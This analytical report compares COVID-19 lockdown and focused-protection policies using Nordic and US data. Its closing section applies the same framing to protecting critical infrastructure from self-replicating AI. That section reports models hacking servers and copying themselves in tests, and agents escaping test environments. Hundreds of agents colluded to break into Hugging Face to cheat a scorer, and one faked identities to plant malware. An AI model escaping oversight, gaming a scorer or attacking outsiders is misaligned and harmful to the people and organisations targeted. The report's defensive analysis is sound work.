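The value of children's schooling matters more to the result. Britain has about ten million pupils. If each lost 35% of a school year, they lost 3.5 million years of schooling in total. Suppose closing schools prevented 10,000 deaths among people with nine years left to live, saving 90,000 years of life. The closures were worthwhile only if a year of a child's schooling is worth less than about nine days of life. If they prevented 100,000 deaths, the threshold rises to about three months. Nobody knows how many deaths school closures alone prevented, but anyone who thinks the smaller number more likely should probably oppose the closures, even while supporting almost every other restriction. For the child, catching the virus meant losing a few days of healthy life at most.

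Some people would reject this kind of addition. They might say a government should not take schooling from children, who gain little from the policy, to protect adults. The same principle counts against focused protection, under which low-risk people would catch the virus partly so that their immunity could protect others. A 30-year-old might accept that risk, but under the Declaration's plan young adults would work normally rather than from home, which would leave a nervous employee little choice.

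The Declaration's proponents had some grounds for complaining that lockdowns shifted infection onto the working class. In spring 2020, the COVID-19 death rate in the most deprived parts of England was more than twice that in the least deprived. Focused protection would have spread infection more evenly by sending professionals who worked from home back to the office. But it would also have raised infection around shop workers and carers, and poor families in crowded homes would have found shielding hardest.

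Focused protection would also have been hard on old people. The Inquiry found that shielding left many people lonely and disrupted their medical care, and that some have never returned to their former lives. Focused protection would have extended shielding to many more people.

A government can partly make up for an unfair burden by paying the people who bear it. The Memorandum called for financial and social programmes alongside restrictions but gave no details. The Declaration proposed no pay for high-risk workers who needed to stay at home.

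## What Sweden, its neighbours and the American states show

Both sides also cite particular places as evidence. Supporters of the Declaration point to Sweden, which never ordered people to stay at home, and Florida, which reopened early. Their critics point to Norway and Denmark, which closed quickly in March 2020 and had far fewer deaths that year than Sweden.

### What Sweden did

Many Swedes changed their behaviour before the authorities asked them to. Mobile phone data in *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021), the second report of the country's official Corona Commission, show that movement dropped quickly in March 2020, before the Public Health Agency advised people to work from home. Most of the official measures were advice. The main legal rules limited public gatherings to 500 people, then to 50 from 29 March, and banned visits to care homes from 1 April. Upper secondary schools and universities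 switched to distance learning in mid-March, but preschools and schools for younger children stayed open.

During the second and third waves, the Swedish government adopted measures it had earlier rejected, including restrictions on restaurants, quarantine for the families of infected people, and masks on public transport. In November 2020 it cut the limit on public gatherings to eight people, and a new law in January 2021 gave it the power to close businesses.

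Sweden's official strategy was to slow the spread of the virus so that hospitals could cope, and to protect the elderly and other vulnerable groups (Lindström, 2024, *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*). This differed from the Declaration's focused protection, under which people at low risk would live normally, because Sweden asked everyone to keep their distance. From March 2020 it gave people over 70 stricter advice. On 22 October, less than three weeks after the Declaration appeared, the Public Health Agency withdrew the stricter advice, partly because isolation was harming them, leaving them with the same advice as everyone else.

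It is less clear whether Sweden wanted herd immunity. Anders Tegnell, who led the response, denied that it was the aim. But Swedish journalists later obtained a March 2020 email in which he suggested to his Finnish counterpart that keeping schools open might help reach herd immunity faster. Lindström writes that the strategy unofficially included a belief that herd immunity would come quickly.

The Great Barrington Declaration's FAQ cites Sweden's open schools with approval, and notes that none of the country's 1.8 million children aged 1 to 15 died of COVID-19 in the first wave. Sweden was partly locked down by the FAQ's broad definition of a lockdown, which includes closed universities and limits on cultural events.

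### One bad year or three average ones

From March to June 2020, Sweden's COVID-19 death rate was ten times that of Norway and Finland and five times that of Denmark, according to a study that Burström, Hemström and colleagues (2024) cite in *The aftermath of COVID-19*. An early assessment was titled *How did Sweden Fail the Pandemic*. In March 2023, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published a chart in which Sweden had the lowest excess mortality in the European Union and the Nordic countries over 2020–22, and many people concluded that Tegnell had been right.

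The estimates in *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) show how both stories arose. The researchers projected each country's expected deaths from its 2010–19 trend and adjusted all four countries to the same mix of ages and sexes.

| Excess deaths per 100,000 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
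| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 |
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 |

Sweden had most of its excess deaths in 2020, before vaccines. Its neighbours had most of theirs in 2022, when they had lifted their restrictions and Omicron infected much of the population. Over three years, Sweden and Norway had about the same excess death rate. The ranges are wide (−6 to 240 for Sweden), so the data cannot show whether Sweden did better or worse than Norway or Denmark.

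Yet Sweden recorded 2,249 COVID-19 deaths per million people over those years and Norway 959, according to The Local's *Fact check* (2023). Preben Aavitsland, of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, told The Local that many frail people in the other countries survived the first year, when they would have died in Sweden, but died in 2022. If someone who would have died in 2022 dies in 2020 instead, the 2020 total rises by one and the 2022 total falls by one. The three-year excess is then zero, although the person lost two years of life. Over a long enough period, every early death disappears from the total in this way.

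Lindström estimated the loss by supposing that Sweden had the same total number of excess deaths but with Norway's timing. About 7,000 people would have died in 2022 instead of 2020, gaining 14,000 years of life between them, or about half a day per person across the whole population. The estimate assumes that none of the 7,000 would have lived beyond 2022. Norway and Denmark didn't have a long lockdown that spring, and both began reopening schools for the youngest pupils in April 2020. This weakens the argument that Sweden's approach was worth a small loss of life because it avoided a long lockdown.

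Sweden compares better over a longer period. Niewiadomski, Wojtasik and Łyszczarz (2026), in *Beyond death counts*, estimated the years of life lost to excess deaths between 2020 and 2023. Dividing their totals by population gives about 950 years per 100,000 people in Denmark, 1,300 in Sweden, 1,400 in Norway and 2,900 in Finland. These figures are also very uncertain, but they don't suggest that Norway did better than Sweden over the whole period.

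That is awkward for the Memorandum's side, since Norway delayed most infections until after vaccination and should have gained a lot from it. Norway had less than half of Sweden's recorded COVID-19 deaths, but other deaths offset much of the gain. *Cause-specific excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway, and Sweden* (Nilsson, Emilsson and colleagues, 2024) found excess deaths from cardiovascular disease in the Nordic countries. Some of these people may otherwise have died in 2020, and others may have died because of missed care or the after-effects of infection. Nobody has worked out how many deaths each of these explains.

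### How the baseline changes the ranking

Excess mortality depends on how many deaths were expected, which statisticians can reasonably estimate in several ways. The table gives the excess for 2020–22 as a percentage of expected deaths. Burström and colleagues calculated the first two rows, the third comes from Our World in Data as reported by The Local, and the last shows the estimates by Forthun and colleagues converted into percentages.

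| Expected deaths taken from | Denmark | Norway | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths, 2015–19 | 6.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Official population projections | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| Trend over 2015–19 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 5.6% | – |
| Trend over 2010–19, adjusted for age and sex | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 7.4% |

Sweden does best of the four in the first two rows, and Denmark does best in the others. The newspaper's chart used a simple average of deaths in 2017–19, much like the first row. An average ignores ageing, and Denmark, with its growing number of old people, should have expected more deaths each year even without a pandemic. Using projections instead removes a third of Denmark's excess and hardly changes Sweden's. Örjan Hemström, the statistician who supplied the newspaper's figures, had also produced a version based on projections, which the newspaper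 didn't use. In that version, Sweden, Denmark and Norway were almost equal.

Sweden's figure for 2020 alone is just as sensitive to the method. *Excess mortality due to Covid-19*, which compared 2020 with the average of the previous four years after allowing for age, put excess mortality at 3%. Forthun and colleagues' estimate works out at 9%. The estimates differ mainly because death rates at each age had been falling for years, and only the second assumes that they would have kept falling. That seems the better assumption, although mortality in Sweden was unusually low in 2019, so some of the deaths counted as excess in 2020 would probably have happened without the pandemic.

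Compared with Europe as a whole, Sweden did well by any of these methods. *The Swedish COVID-19 approach* ranked 42 European countries from highest to lowest excess mortality over 2020–22 and placed Sweden 37th, with 158 excess deaths per 100,000 against a median of 351. A country without a stay-at-home order was therefore not bound to end up among the worst, but the ranking doesn't show that Sweden's policy caused its good result, because countries also differed in other ways. Bulgaria, which had the highest rate at 1,080, had a less healthy population and very low vaccination.

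The other Nordic countries are better matches for Sweden, but luck still differed between them. Stockholm's schools had their winter break in the last week of February, when the virus was spreading in the Alps, and the Commission reported that European regions with a break that week had appreciably higher excess mortality in the spring. Some also suggest that Sweden had an unusual number of frail old people after low mortality in 2019. Burström and colleagues cite researchers who compared Sweden with Denmark, found that this explained only a small part of the difference, and thought policy mattered more.

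### The Commission's verdict

The final report of Sweden's Corona Commission (2022) called the choice of voluntary measures "fundamentally correct" but found that the measures were too few and came too late. The Commission said Sweden should have temporarily closed indoor meeting places such as restaurants, shopping centres and hairdressers in mid-March 2020, and should have told people returning from winter holidays to stay at home for at least a week. It thought it remarkable that the government waited until 29 March to limit gatherings to 50 people.

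Testing was slow too. In April the government set a target of 100,000 tests a week and didn't meet it until September, partly because regional and national authorities argued over who should pay. The agency published its first guidance on contact tracing in late July, after the first wave had ended.

The Commission was harsher about care of the elderly. Sweden had assumed that it could protect old people while the virus spread, and this turned out to be "more of a hope than a plan of action". The Commission's researchers concluded that staff, rather than relatives, had brought the virus into care homes, so the ban on visits may have achieved little. Homes with high staff turnover had a higher risk of deaths. An earlier report, which Gript quotes, also blamed long-known structural shortcomings that had left the homes unprepared. But in the second wave, even though staff had protective equipment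 and much more testing, residents were again at high risk and infection in the homes still followed infection in the community.

The Commission was not convinced that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns were necessary. It pointed out that many countries that used them had done worse than Sweden, and said that such restrictions on freedom were hard to defend except against extreme threats. It also approved of keeping schools open for younger children. The Swedish studies of learning suggest that these children did not fall behind.

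Open schools spread some infection to adults. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that teachers in Sweden's open lower secondary schools were about twice as likely to test positive as teachers in the upper secondary schools that had moved online. Parents of children in the open schools had only about 17% higher odds of infection than parents of slightly older children studying at home. This study is better evidence about schools than a comparison of Sweden with Norway, because the groups it compared lived in the same country under otherwise identical rules.

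### Macedo and Lee on the American states

American states should be easier to compare than countries, because they shared a federal government and got vaccines at the same time. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, compares them and is critical of the pandemic response. Macedo and Lee summarised the argument in *How Did We Fare on COVID-19*.

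State policies hardly differed at first. In March and April 2020, forty-three governors issued stay-at-home orders, and all but one closed nonessential businesses. The seven states without a stay-at-home order were Arkansas, Iowa, Nebraska, North and South Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, according to the Claremont Review of Books. Peterson's (2025) sympathetic review is therefore wrong about the spring when it describes Democratic leaders closing businesses and schools while Republicans did not. By summer, policies differed by party. Stay-at-home orders lasted an average of 73 days under Democratic governors and 28 under Republicans, and the twelve most Republican states had 60% more in-person schooling in 2020–21 than the twelve most Democratic.

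Macedo and Lee compared COVID-19 deaths across states grouped by presidential vote. In April 2021, when every adult could get a vaccine, Republican and Democratic states had nearly the same death rate. By January 2023, the rate was almost 30% higher in Republican-leaning states, which had lower vaccination rates. Macedo and Lee found no benefit from stricter rules after adjusting for the share of people over 65, obesity, urbanisation and health insurance. Lee told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the difference before vaccines was not statistically significant.

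But a difference can be real and still fail that test. By the end of April 2021, state death rates averaged roughly 165 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 60. In a comparison of 25 strict states with 25 lenient ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 33 deaths per 100,000, or a fifth of the average. The comparison could easily miss the effect of rules that prevented a sixth of the deaths in the stricter half of the country, or around 50,000 deaths. Adjusting for age and health narrows the margin, but probably not enough to rule out an effect of that size.

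Macedo and Lee accept this in a reply to their critics. They say that the benefits of restrictions are "unproven" and that they never claimed restrictions achieved nothing. Their original essay made a stronger claim, that stricter policies appear "not to have saved lives". The weaker claim is well supported, and it still matters because people who want to close schools for a year should be able to show some benefit.

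### The critics' replies

Adam Gaffney, an intensive care physician, wrote in Boston Review that comparisons between states "reveal little in themselves" because so many other things affect mortality. He argued instead that reduced contact must have slowed the coronavirus, since influenza and similar infections nearly vanished in the first year of the pandemic. Macedo and Lee answered that the coronavirus did not vanish, and that it may have crowded out the other viruses.

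Gaffney's argument is stronger. If people halve their contacts, the R of a flu falls from 1.3 to 0.65 and the flu dies out, while the R of a coronavirus falls from 3 to 1.5 and the virus keeps spreading, but more slowly. We would therefore expect flu to disappear after a large fall in contact, but its disappearance doesn't show how much of that fall came from government orders. Gaffney himself says some of the hardest sacrifices were voluntary.

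O'Connor and Weatherall, philosophers of science, pointed out that in 2021 the five states with the highest age-adjusted death rates leaned Republican and the five with the lowest leaned Democratic, with a threefold difference in rates. Macedo and Lee reply, correctly, that most of 2021 came after vaccines became available. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski objected that New York and Massachusetts had their worst outbreaks before anyone was prepared, which makes Democratic states look worse than their later policies warrant. Macedo and Lee say they dropped the Democratic states with the earliest and worst outbreaks and still found no benefit.

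They also cite a Yale study that matched voter registrations to death records in Florida and Ohio. Republican voters had higher excess mortality than Democrats of the same age after vaccines became available to all adults, but not before. Silver, in *The 2 key facts about US Covid policy that everyone should know*, uses it to show that the later gap between states is not an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of inferring things about individuals from group averages. The study is good evidence about vaccines but provides little evidence about restrictions, because Republicans and Democrats in each state lived under the same governor's orders.

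A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* estimated that better control could have averted 300,000 American deaths before vaccines, which would be about half of all COVID-19 deaths in the country by then. The letter attributes that better control to choices by both policymakers and the public, "generally short of lockdowns", so the estimate is compatible with stay-at-home orders having had little effect.

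### Florida and California

Florida came closer to the Declaration's policy than Sweden did. It had a stay-at-home order in April 2020 but told its schools to reopen in August. On 24 September its governor, Ron DeSantis, held a public discussion with Bhattacharya and Kulldorff, and the next day he lifted the state's limits on restaurants. California issued new stay-at-home orders in December 2020 and kept most of its pupils at home until the spring of 2021.

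A fair comparison has to adjust for age, because 21% of Floridians are 65 or older, compared with 15% of Californians. At the COVID-19 Forecasting Team's fatality rates, the same level of infection would kill roughly 37% more people per capita in Florida than in California. The table uses official death counts, and its last row roughly adjusts them for age.

| COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 | To the end of April 2021 | May 2021 to early March 2023 |
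|---|---|---|
| California | 155 | 100 |
| Florida | 165 | 240 |
| Florida, adjusted to California's ages | 120 | 175 |

Before vaccines were open to all adults, Florida did about a quarter better than California after the adjustment. Afterwards it did much worse, mainly because of a severe Delta wave in the summer of 2021. The comparison can therefore support either side, depending on the period chosen.

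The earlier figures are evidence against the idea that long closures helped California fare better than Florida. They don't show how California would have fared under Florida's rules, because Los Angeles has many large families in crowded homes and the two states' weather drives people indoors at different times of year. The gap in vaccination rates was too small to explain most of the later difference in deaths. At the end of July 2021, about 49% of Floridians and 53% of Californians were fully vaccinated.

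### Policy, behaviour and timing

Macedo and Lee have a good answer to the objection that governments lock down when they expect many deaths. In the American states, party politics predicted restrictions much better than the severity of the outbreak did. But party is also correlated with how people live, whom they trust and how careful they are, so comparing states by party does not isolate the effect of the restrictions.

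The objection is harder to answer in comparisons between countries. Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel ran nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries and found no consistent pattern linking government policies to outcomes. Their models adjusted for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide trends, but not for the possibility that a country closed its schools because its own outbreak was getting worse.

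Other researchers have built a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted mix of countries whose outbreaks resembled Sweden's until they locked down. They treat the later difference between the real and synthetic countries as the effect of a lockdown. *Critique of SCM Studies on COVID Policy* (2026) argues that these results come from matching the countries over too short a period. Lockdowns began within a few weeks of the first outbreaks, so there was little data to match.

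Average strictness can also hide differences in timing. Burström and colleagues report that from March to June 2020 Sweden's average score on Oxford University's index of government responses was similar to Norway's and Finland's. Its score was lower only in March and April, but that was when infections were multiplying fastest, and Sweden had ten times their death rate. A study that correlates deaths with average strictness, as Macedo and Lee's does, would miss a benefit from acting two weeks earlier.

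None of these places tested the Declaration's whole plan. Sweden asked even low-risk people to be careful. Florida mostly stopped asking, but it had no programme for shielding the millions of older people who lived outside care homes. The Nordic figures are still relevant to the hardest part of the plan, shielding the vulnerable. By October 2021, COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes amounted to 7% of nursing home beds in Sweden, 2.4% in Denmark and 0.7% in Norway and Finland. Norway's homes were safer than Sweden's mostly because there was less virus outside them. Nursing homes accounted for 32% of COVID-19 deaths in Norway and 38% in Sweden, and Norway's share would have been much smaller if better shielding had been the main reason.

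## The assumptions behind protecting key systems from spreading AI

People who want to protect power grids, hospitals, payment networks and weapons controls from self-copying AI have to work out how much the safety of those systems depends on conditions everywhere else. The Nordic nursing homes faced the same issue.

If AI systems spread on computers that nobody controls, and nobody can remove them, governments could adopt focused defence, the counterpart of focused protection. They would defend the systems whose failure would do the gravest harm and tolerate the spread elsewhere. Under the counterpart of suppression, they would hunt for copies wherever they run and deny them machines, money and network links to keep their numbers low.

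Computer scientists have applied the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses since 1991, when Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White did so at IBM. This report adds the comparison with the dispute of October 2020, both to that work and to the proposals for hardening infrastructure or fighting a rogue AI, which rest on security engineering and public policy. Neither source should be cited as support for a parallel between a power station and a care home.

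### How far AI systems can already spread

Nobody has yet reported an AI system that keeps itself running and multiplies on other people's computers. But models can already do many of the separate tasks this would require, and they have improved quickly.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks they would need to perform to copy themselves, such as renting computing power and setting up a working copy on it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, because they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A system that managed each of five steps 60% of the time would complete all five only 8% of the time. AISI points out that a model that fails these tests probably can't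 replicate, though one that passes them all might still be unable to put the steps together.

In May 2026 Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps in sequence. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), they told models to break into a server and install a working AI model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Neither model can access its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so both installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Qwen models also copied themselves, in up to 33% of runs. In one test, a Qwen model given a single instruction spread from its first machine to three more, on three continents, in under three hours.

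The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and the expensive graphics chips that a large model needs. The instructions also told the models which server to attack. Air and colleagues did not test whether the models could find suitable servers, which they think would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. But even an agent with a low success rate may well succeed if it can keep trying. At 6% per attempt, it has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

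Some agents have attacked outside systems without being told to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Roughly 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined in breaking into Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

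Later that month, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a British test acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one of them faked identities to plant malware. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes the same day, including a break-in at a real website.

All these agents depended on computers that their testers controlled. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the attack on Hugging Face faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, therefore distinguishes full escape, which has not happened, from breaking in and breaking out, which both have.

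The premise that AI copies are loose and nobody can remove them is not yet true, but it may be soon. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered the agents that four leading companies were using internally. METR concluded that those agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

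### Hardening and suppression

Proposals to harden key systems usually use the term "resilience", meaning the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and says it must become central. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for national strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare for advanced AI without racing towards it or restricting progress. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

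AI companies have also begun giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and maintainers of widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could look for software flaws. OpenAI has a similar scheme for vetted security teams.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American research institute RAND, make the most ambitious case for hardening in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They argue that even a superintelligent AI would have to obey the limits of physics and computation, and that engineers could use those limits to deny it access, slow it down and expose it.

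Few people advocate the most drastic forms of suppression. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways to fight an AI that had already spread worldwide: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing other AI programs against it. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable. Under milder proposals, which borrow from the control of nuclear and chemical weapons, governments would track advanced chips and companies would guard their models' weights against theft.

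Most supporters of resilience want it in addition to such controls. Kapoor and colleagues favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to limits on how companies develop and release models. That puts them closer to the Memorandum than to the Declaration. Focused defence alone is a fallback for when removal has failed, whereas the Declaration proposed letting the virus spread in the expectation that immunity would follow.

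### Listing the key systems

The American government names 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, water and health care. Those sectors contain about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, many of them in small towns with no computer security staff. A government could guard a hundred systems closely, but not 50,000. It would have to choose a cut-off, as the Great Barrington Declaration would have needed an age cut-off, and a short list would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

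A key system can also fail because it depends on something that nobody thought to list. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were under 1% of the world's Windows computers, but the crashes grounded flights, delayed operations and knocked out some emergency call lines. Officials could add such suppliers to the list, but they would then have to consider those suppliers' own suppliers. Van Bunnik and colleagues had the same difficulty when they modelled shielding for COVID-19, because adding the people who lived with or cared for the vulnerable doubled the group under special rules.

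Ordinary machines can also threaten key systems if enough of them are compromised. In 2018, Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton showed in simulations that hijacked air conditioners and heaters could destabilise a power grid without anyone breaking into the grid itself. A plan that tolerates AI spreading among household devices would have to account for this risk.

Infrastructure also changes faster than people age. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming integral to how American infrastructure works, and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. When a utility hands its scheduling to an AI model, the model's supplier becomes a key system too, and the utility may not tell anyone about the change.

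Doctors could not change the age that put people at high risk from COVID-19, but officials can make a system less critical. A hospital with paper records and its own generator can lose its network for a day without many deaths. A country with spare transformers in storage can repair a damaged grid in weeks instead of waiting a year or more for new ones. Resilience has most to offer here because it reduces the number of systems that must never fail.

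### Keeping them apart

Care homes could not shut out the virus because staff who went home at night could bring it back. Spreading AI could reach key systems in a similar way, through the contractors, software updates and remote connections they depend on.

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's network link that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and operators had a backup that did not depend on the network. In 2015 hackers used remote access to cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 about 18,000 organisations installed a SolarWinds software update that contained a Russian back door.

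An air gap, which disconnects a system completely, works better but not perfectly. The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed an air gap. It also objects that if human attackers have beaten many of the safeguards RAND relies on, nobody should expect those safeguards to stop a superintelligence by default.

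That is a fair objection to any single safeguard. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that layers of safeguards would make an attacker's job harder and increase its chances of being caught. They propose, for example, requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI could persuade one operator 10% of the time, it would persuade three only one time in a thousand, provided they decide independently. But if all three trust the same forged order from headquarters, the second and third approvals add little protection.

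Isolation would also block a power station's security fixes, which arrive through the same update channel that an attacker might use. Care homes did not have this problem in 2020, because infected carers and vaccines arrived by different routes. The 17 French nursing homes whose staff moved in managed several weeks of near-total isolation. A power station might do the same in an emergency, but if it stayed isolated permanently, it would fall steadily further behind on security fixes.

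Keeping AI out is even harder if operators already use it in the system. For example, a model that schedules a grid's power stations does not need to break in. Sourbut lists infiltration by an insider as another hypothetical kind of rogue activity.

### When a single leak is a catastrophe

The leak formula gives each shielded person's chance of infection, and any reduction in that chance saves lives. If 100 care homes each have a 2% chance of an outbreak, two will have one on average, which would have been a very good result in 2020.

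Suppose that 100 weapons controls each have an independent 2% chance of a breach, and that any breach is a catastrophe. The chance that all of them hold is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The same level of protection would have saved nearly all the care homes, but here it leaves an 87% chance of catastrophe.

| Number of systems | All hold if each has a 2% chance of breach | If each has 0.5% | If each has 0.1% |
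|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 0.7% | 37% |

A government that wanted a 90% chance of keeping all 100 systems safe would have to cut each one's risk from about 2% to about 0.1%. If these are yearly risks, the chance of keeping them all safe for ten years would still be only 37%.

If all 100 systems run the same program, and the only risk is a 2% chance that it has a flaw, there is a 98% chance that none is breached and a 2% chance that all are. The average number of breaches is still two. For weapons controls this is much better than independent risks, because even one breach is a catastrophe and shared software makes it less likely that there will be any. For hospitals it is much worse, because patients can be moved to the other 98 if two fail, but not if all 100 do.

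A breach also doesn't have to become a catastrophe. In Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. If operators can stop 19 out of 20 breaches from turning into disasters, a 2% chance of a breach becomes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, and the chance that all 100 systems avoid catastrophe rises from 13% to 90%. Good recovery plans can reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as a twentyfold improvement in security, but they don't help with anything irreversible, such as a missile launch.

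Norway's experience suggests that reducing the threat outside key systems would also improve the odds. If each system's risk were proportional to the number of hostile copies, cutting the copies to a tenth would lower that risk from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 100 systems hold would be 82%.

But for AI, exposure probably isn't proportional to the number of copies, because a copy that finds a way into a power station can tell the rest, which a virus can't do. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent found a technique, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds then switched to it. So once a few copies have found a serious flaw, they could be nearly as dangerous as many. However, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Reducing the number of copies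 would therefore help, but a tenfold cut might reduce the danger by much less than tenfold.

### What would replace herd immunity

The Declaration assumed that the epidemic would run short of people to infect, and that shielding could then end. A spreading AI would not run short of targets, because a wiped and restarted machine is as vulnerable as before unless its owner also fixes the flaw that let the AI in, and manufacturers keep making new machines.

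An AI could also rent its machines. Longterm Wiki's summary of METR's 2024 analysis says that rogue agents could buy computing power and hide it well enough to make a shutdown impractical. METR's researchers disagreed about whether barely capable agents would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. The shortage of chips currently limits rogue agents. Most computers can't run a capable model, and governments could try to keep rogue agents away from the ones that can.

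The closest thing to vaccination is patching, which means installing a fix for a known flaw. To see when patched machines protect unpatched ones, suppose that an infected machine would reach β new machines an hour if nobody had patched, that owners have patched a share p of the vulnerable machines, and that an infected machine stays infected for T hours. Each infected machine then infects

R = β × (1 − p) × T

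others. Spread dies out when R is below 1, so the share to patch is 1 − 1/(βT), the same form as the herd immunity threshold.

Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver estimated that β was about 1.8 per hour for Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in July 2001.

| Average time before someone removes the worm | R with no further patching | Share of the remaining vulnerable machines to patch |
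|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 44% |
| 1 day | 43 | 98% |
| 10 days | 430 | 99.8% |

If infected machines stay infected for a day or more, almost every owner has to patch before those who haven't gain any lasting protection. Microsoft had published the fix for Code Red's flaw a month before the outbreak, and the fix for Slammer's six months before. Slammer still infected at least 75,000 computers, about 90% of them within ten minutes. Patches protected the machines that had them but did not produce herd immunity. Removing the worms quickly would have done more for owners who hadn't patched, though nobody could have removed Slammer within ten minutes.

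The same model gives a rough test for spreading AI. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intruder. If defenders remove each copy after ten days, the number of copies shrinks only when each takes more than ten days, on average, to produce another. In the Palisade tests, copying took 30 to 60 minutes once a model had found a target. The search time on the open internet is unknown, so R for a spreading AI could be anywhere from well below 1 to several hundred.

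Patched machines protect others by using up an attacker's time. The Code Red and Slammer worms chose addresses largely at random, so they wasted attempts on patched machines. An AI that selects its targets would waste fewer attempts. A patch also closes only one flaw, much as a vaccine may protect against only one strain. In Palisade's chain of three break-ins, each server had a different kind of flaw.

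Some patches do protect other people's machines. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that in networks where a few machines have very many connections, protecting machines at random does little to stop an infection, but protecting the best-connected ones can stop it. For spreading AI, the best-connected places probably include cloud companies, software repositories and sites that host downloadable models, so protecting them is a form of suppression.

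### What a delay would buy

People who delayed infection in 2020 were waiting for a vaccine. Defenders against AI would have no such definite event to wait for, but they could use the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when bad actors can use it in practice. The companies' early-access schemes are meant to create such a gap.

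The value of a delay depends on whether defences improve faster than the systems attacking them. In the earlier example of 100 weapons controls, if each has a 2% chance of breach in the first year and better defences halve that chance every year, the odds that all 100 hold indefinitely are only 2%, because most of the risk falls in the early years. If suppression keeps AI from spreading for two years while defences keep improving, the odds rise to 37%, and a five-year delay raises them to 88%. But if attackers improve as fast as defenders, each control's yearly risk stays at 2% and a delay only postpones it. If attackers improve faster, the controls are less safe at the end of the delay than at the start.

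Attackers have improved very fast by the available measures. In Palisade's tests, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in seven months. An 81% success rate can't rise much further, but the next models could succeed against harder targets.

Defenders can use the same models. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and automatically fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

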